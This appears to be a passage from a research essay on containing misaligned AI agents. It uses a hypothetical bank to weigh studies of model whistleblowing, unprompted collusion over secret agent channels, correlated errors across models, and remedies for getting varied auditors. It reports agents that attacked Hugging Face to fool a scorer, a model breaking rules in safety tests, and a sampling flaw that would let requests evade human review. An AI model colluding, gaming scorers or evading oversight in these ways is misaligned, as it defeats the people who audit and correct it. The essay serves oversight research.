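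### Models that report people

Models sometimes report human wrongdoing on their own initiative. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes two tests of this. SnitchBench uses email records and transcripts to measure how often an agent contacts the authorities or the media after seeing evidence of great harm. WhistleBench also counts writing an unauthorised file as a report. It varies how complex the task is, how far the situation is framed in moral terms, how closely the instructions lay out the work, and which tools the agent has.

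Like the agents on the message board, the model in these tests has been trained both to follow instructions and to prevent harm, and these aims conflict when it comes across something harmful in the middle of a job. The situations differ in most other respects. In a test such as SnitchBench, somebody else is responsible for the harm, and the agent can see the evidence and use an email tool to act on it. The agents on the board were breaking the rules themselves, wanted what the attack might bring them, and had no approved way to contact anyone.

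A bank's managers can choose the features that WhistleBench varies. A crooked banker could give his copies complicated work, describe it in neutral terms and provide no email. An honest owner worried about this could require the opposite, and give every copy a way to contact the regulator that the banker could not block. If reporting rates vary with these choices, a model has no single rate of whistleblowing, and a reassuring score under one arrangement might be a poor guide to how its copies would behave at a bank that had chosen another.

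### Private channels between agents

Researchers have also tested whether agents will collude when they get an easy opportunity. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents a joint task, such as dividing up software repairs or transferring patients between hospitals. The agents first discussed the task, and then each made its own choices. In some runs, two agents had a secret channel, though nobody had told them to use it against the rest.

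The researchers described the possible outcomes with a mixture of two goals. If *F*ₙ is the group's score on the task and *F*꜀ is the score on some private goal of the two agents, each of the two behaves as if it wanted to maximise

(1 − λ)*F*ₙ + λ*F*꜀

When λ is 0, the agent is entirely loyal to the group, and when λ is 1, it cares only about the private goal. Nakamura and colleagues call it "unprompted collusion" when an agent's instructions correspond to a λ of 0 but it behaves as if λ were above 0.

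The study measured the damage from collusion by comparing the group's score with the score it would have reached without collusion. Suppose five copies at the bank divide up the branches to inspect and would normally find 100 errors. If two of them privately reserve the easiest branches for each other and the group finds only 88, the damage is the 12 missed errors, regardless of how friendly the messages sounded.

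Most of the nineteen models tended to collude in this sense when they had a secret channel, but the word can cover quite mild behaviour. In one example, an agent told its partner that it was claiming a high-priority task that suited it, and suggested that the partner take something else to avoid duplicating work. This would be ordinary coordination between human colleagues. The researchers also found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in writing to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive. In such cases, the messages show an intention that the outcome would not reveal, but someone who read only the messages would overestimate the harm.

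The experiment mainly measured whether agents would take an opportunity to collude, not whether a colleague would expose them. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), ordinary agents instructed to flag suspicious behaviour never flagged the colluders among them, but they may have failed to notice them, since separate AI monitors also missed many. Copies at the bank that process invoices all day may likewise be willing to report a fraud but let one pass because it looks like another invoice.

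### From reporting a person to reporting a copy

A model that reports dishonest bankers may not report dishonest copies of itself, even if it has no loyalty to its own kind. Suppose 100 kinds of shortcut are possible at a bank, and the model considers 90 of them wrong and 10 acceptable. If a human banker takes all 100, the copies will object to 90. A copy of the model takes only the 10 it considers acceptable, and the other copies don't object because they share its judgement. The model would therefore detect 90 per cent of the misconduct in a test with human culprits but none among its own copies, and the bank's records would show no misconduct by the copies.

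The example assumes that copies do only what they consider acceptable. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task and continued anyway. This makes it more plausible that copies could check each other, because a copy with nothing to gain from the scorer might condemn what a copy under pressure had done. Sol's work for the investigators is consistent with this, although its sympathy for the agents in the logs suggests that having a different role may not be enough.

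Sympathy of that kind may come from adopting the viewpoint of whoever wrote the text the model is reading, rather than from loyalty to copies in particular. If so, the model would make the same excuses for a banker after reading a year of his emails. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to show a model the same misconduct attributed in turn to a person, an unrelated AI and its own copy.

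The kind of reporting that matters depends on whether the danger comes from a human or from the copies. If a crooked banker commands obedient copies, customers need a copy that will report him, and tests with human culprits measure roughly that. If the copies themselves are misaligned, customers need a copy that will report other copies, and managers who see a high score on tests with human culprits could trust their copies when they should not.

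## Whether different models can supply the missing variety

A bank that doubts whether its AI copies would report one another could buy AI auditors from a different company, train some of its copies differently, or tell some to look for misconduct. All of these remedies depend on the new AIs going wrong in different situations from the old ones. Software engineers relied on the same assumption decades before language models, and two of them tested it.

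### Independent programs that fail together

In N-version programming, a method that dates from 1978, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the programs and takes a vote on their answers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, although language models have recently made them much cheaper. In theory, if each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

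For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed.

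About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students had not copied from each other, but some parts of a problem are harder than the rest, and people who work alone can make mistakes on the same parts.

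Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, and they did not conclude that variety was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that three versions deciding by majority failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 600. In another experiment the advantage ranged from 2 to 64 times, and it was smallest where the versions were most reliable.

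If one auditor can raise the alarm, the bank doesn't need a majority. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so on every test at least 19 gave the right answer. That is encouraging for anyone who needs only one correct objection, though the regulator still has to tell a correct objection from a false one.

### Mistakes that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

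Using models from different companies made little difference to how often they made the same mistakes. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when their designs and developers differed. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

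They also simulated a job market, which resembles the search for a dissenter because an applicant needs only one firm to disagree with the others. Each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked its model at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. Some firms picked the same model, but that explains only part of the increase, since even ten independent models would have left out only about 6 per cent.

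*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 test of 15 models, shows that the benefit of using different models depends heavily on whether the bank wants a vote or an objection. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a person who didn't know the law could not have picked out the correct answer.

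Several recent papers report how strongly errors correlate. If every answer is about equally unreliable and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of N answers is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × *r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and also gives a typical range for human forecasters. The two papers used different tasks, so only large differences between the rows are informative.

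| Who answers | Correlation between errors | Independent answers that thirty are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Models from three leading developers, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| People, forecasts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 8 |

Thirty different models are only slightly better than thirty copies of one model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* therefore advises organisations to treat unanimity among AI agents as a possible warning sign when the situation is new or ambiguous.

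Some mixtures of models add more variety than others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one whose weights anyone can download. A bank might therefore gain more by pairing its best model with a weaker one of another kind than by buying the two best models on the market.

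### When the auditor resembles the worker

Shared mistakes are especially awkward when one model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a fair measure of likeness, because two good models agree often simply by being right. If two auditors are each right about 90 per cent of payments, independently, they will both be right or both be wrong about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure counts only agreement beyond that:

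similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the auditors actually agree 91 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, though the small Qwen had scored 41 per cent and the Llama 51 on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same problem and explained that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

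An auditor from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the workers, so the bank would have to measure how often this happens, and measure again whenever either company updated its model. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable, so a pair that differed enough last year may not now.

### Likeness in open-ended answers

Good models might give similar answers to exam questions because those questions have right answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with no right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between responses from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average between responses from different models ranged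 from 0.71 to 0.82. When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote advertisements for a phone case, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to one request normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of responses scored above 0.8 even when they answered the same request with different ideas. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of their similarity. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison. In a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 models, about 80 per cent compared time to a river, but the rest included comparisons to pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Rewording the request reliably produced more varied responses.

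### Why models from different companies are alike

Nearly all of these models learn by predicting the next word, and their developers train them on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that the models have similar internal designs and that developers use overlapping methods to make them helpful and harmless. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, though they could not check this because the companies keep most training details secret.

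Training on another model's output can spread its habits directly. Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an existing model to write or grade examples for the next one. If two rival companies use the same model for this, its misjudgements can enter both products. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learning from a weaker one improved more when the two differed. This gives developers a commercial reason to value variety, even though this kind of training may gradually reduce it.

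Some of the agreement comes from the questions themselves, as it did for the students who forgot about 180 degrees. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its errors are mostly on questions that have a tempting wrong answer or whose official answer is mistaken.

Other shared habits are harder to explain. In their experiments with identifiers, Ezaki and colleagues compared how different models responded to the same string of digits. GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent expected if they had chosen independently. Nobody had told them to use the digits, yet models from two competing companies followed the same rule. Models that used other rules agreed less.

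### Knowledge, style and moral disposition

Two clerks can differ in what they know, how they write and what they are willing to do. A clerk who knows the rules on signatures may spot a forgery that her colleague misses. But if neither clerk would ever contradict a manager, differences in their knowledge or writing style don't protect the customers.

Exam answers, estimates and forecasts measure knowledge and reasoning, while the metaphors mostly measure style. Knowledge matters somewhat for containment, because a model won't report a fraud it mistakes for ordinary business. But two models that make identical mistakes about Colombian law could respond very differently to an order to rob pensioners, and two that know very different things could both obey it.

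Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, came closer to measuring moral disposition. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option reflected a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence, and recorded how often each of ten American and Chinese models chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Correlations between pairs of Americans who answered some of the same questions ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

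That contrast probably exaggerates the difference. Each person answered only about 110 questions and each model answered thousands, so chance distorted the people's profiles much more than the models'. A profile also shows only how often a model chose each value overall, so two models with matching profiles may still disagree about many dilemmas.

The models' average profile also correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with the people's average. If every model resembles an average person, a bank staffed with ten different models may have the ordinary decency most people share, but lack anyone who would speak up when most people would not.

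Other evidence suggests more moral variety. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short stories about moral wrongs and found that models from different developers consistently weighted kinds of moral concern differently. Models also behaved differently in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, where Mythos 5 broke the rules far more often than any other model. But a model that behaves well may still ignore the misconduct of others. A bank would need to know whether one company's model reports misconduct by another's, and neither a questionnaire about values nor a count of each model's own offences can establish that.

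### How far the case for diverse research teams applies

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) use the history of science and mathematical models of groups to argue that great discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent system. A diverse group tries more approaches, so when one researcher gets stuck, another can make progress. Watson and Crick, for example, worked out the structure of DNA with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. A group can also have cautious members who keep its results reliable and bold ones who try unlikely ideas, and it is difficult for one researcher to do both.

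Diverse groups also take longer to abandon an unpopular idea. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, and research into bacteria as the cause nearly disappeared. A few dissenters continued that research and eventually produced decisive evidence that they were right.

The ulcer example is the most relevant to containment because it shows how a small minority can correct a large majority. But doctors on both sides wanted to cure ulcers, so good evidence could persuade them. The crooked banker already knows the accounts are false. If an auditor gives him decisive evidence, he is more likely to replace the auditor than to correct the accounts, so variety helps only if the auditor can report to somebody else.

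Being able to try more approaches helps a group pursue harmful goals as well as good ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer, and a more varied group might have thought of better ones. Bold members are also more dangerous outside research. In research, a bad hypothesis usually wastes some time, but an agent with access to customers' money can act on a bad idea before anyone reviews it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

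Singer and Garzino Demo consider it an advantage that AI agents avoid the personal friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run. But friction can help contain bad actors, since a clerk who dislikes a colleague may be the one who reports him. Their proposal to reward agents that successfully depart from the consensus is more helpful to the bank. Much like a reward for informers, it gives an agent a reason to object that doesn't depend on its having an unusual character.

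### Choosing between the remedies

Whether extra variety makes the bank safer depends on what the new workers have the power to do. Suppose that the bank uses three models, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to open false accounts. If each model can open accounts alone, the crooked banker needs only one that is willing. If every account needs the approval of all three, he needs them all. The beta-binomial model gives his chance of success:

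| Correlation between models | Any one can open accounts | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a little variety among the models helps the customers if each model can block a payment on its own. But if each can also move money on its own, variety helps the banker, because he can try each model until one agrees. The bank should therefore let additional models stop and report payments, but not move money on their own.

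Buying models from several companies protects the bank against a fault, or a corrupt order, that affects only one company's training. The evidence on shared mistakes suggests that it protects much less against faults that come from common data and methods. The bank has to test every model and may have to accept a weaker one to get a real difference. It may also add a model that behaves worse than the ones it already has. In the July tests, for example, five models had clean records and Mythos 5 had the worst.

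The bank would also struggle to prove that two models' rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish such independence for software that must almost never fail. To be 95 per cent confident that two models fail together less than once in a million cases, the bank would need to see about three million realistic cases without a joint failure, and it cannot convincingly stage that many serious frauds.

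Singer and Garzino Demo expect the deepest differences to come from models with different training data or internal designs, because such models should make different kinds of errors. They add that the "experts" inside many current models do not count as this kind of variety, since a developer trains them together towards one objective. Training a separate model from scratch is extremely expensive. Fine-tuning an existing one is cheaper but may leave its underlying dispositions unchanged.

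Training has the advantage of directly targeting the disposition that containment needs, because a developer can reward some models for reporting wrongdoing in realistic exercises. The developer would also have to reward them for staying quiet about honest transfers, or they might accuse everyone. Each new training run could also introduce a hidden fault, and an auditor trained to distrust its managers could be harder to correct if its judgement went wrong.

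**Giving the copies different roles and instructions** is the easiest remedy, and a bank could try it the same day. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that even the language of a question can shift a model's moral judgements. Instructions can also change which value a model acts on. When Huang and colleagues told four models to act as a person who held a particular value, the models usually chose the matching action, though slightly less often than when they only had to identify it.

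Giving one model different instructions is less effective against mistakes that come from its weights. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models express the same programming task in two formal languages. On one set of tasks, when both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when the model used a single language. On another set, using two languages lowered the rate from 10 to 6 per cent. Singer and Garzino Demo likewise doubt that a model told to play devil's advocate gives an independent check, because the critic has the same gaps in its knowledge as the author.

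An honest manager can tell one copy in ten to look for fraud, but a dishonest successor can delete that instruction or tell the copies to behave like ruthless traders. Assigning roles therefore helps mainly against disloyal copies, and does little against a disloyal manager unless someone outside the manager's control assigns the roles.

Putting people in key posts would add variety, because a human auditor's career, conscience and fear of prison did not come from any developer's training run. The correlations between human forecasters suggest that people also make more varied mistakes than models do. But people are slow and expensive. If a bank's AI copies process a million payments a day and one person can check 200, the bank needs 50 people to check 1 per cent of them.

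Somebody also has to choose which payments those people see. Ezaki and colleagues told four models to pick about 1 per cent of customer requests at random and send them to human review. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol sent 17 of the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest hundredth of the possible range, and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this and could choose an identifier could have avoided review. In an earlier batch of the same size, one of the other three models sent four requests, another sent two and the third sent none. As in the group task, supplying random numbers largely solved the problem, so the bank should use ordinary software to select the payments.

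People can steal and take bribes, and a bank that keeps only a few human employees gives each one more power. It would be wise to give them roles in which they can best stop fraud with the least opportunity to commit it, such as receiving the copies' reports or approving changes to the copies' instructions, and to have at least two people make each decision. They also need their own sources of information, such as phone calls to customers. A human auditor who knows the bank only through its model's summaries will probably approve a false account if the model labels it routine.
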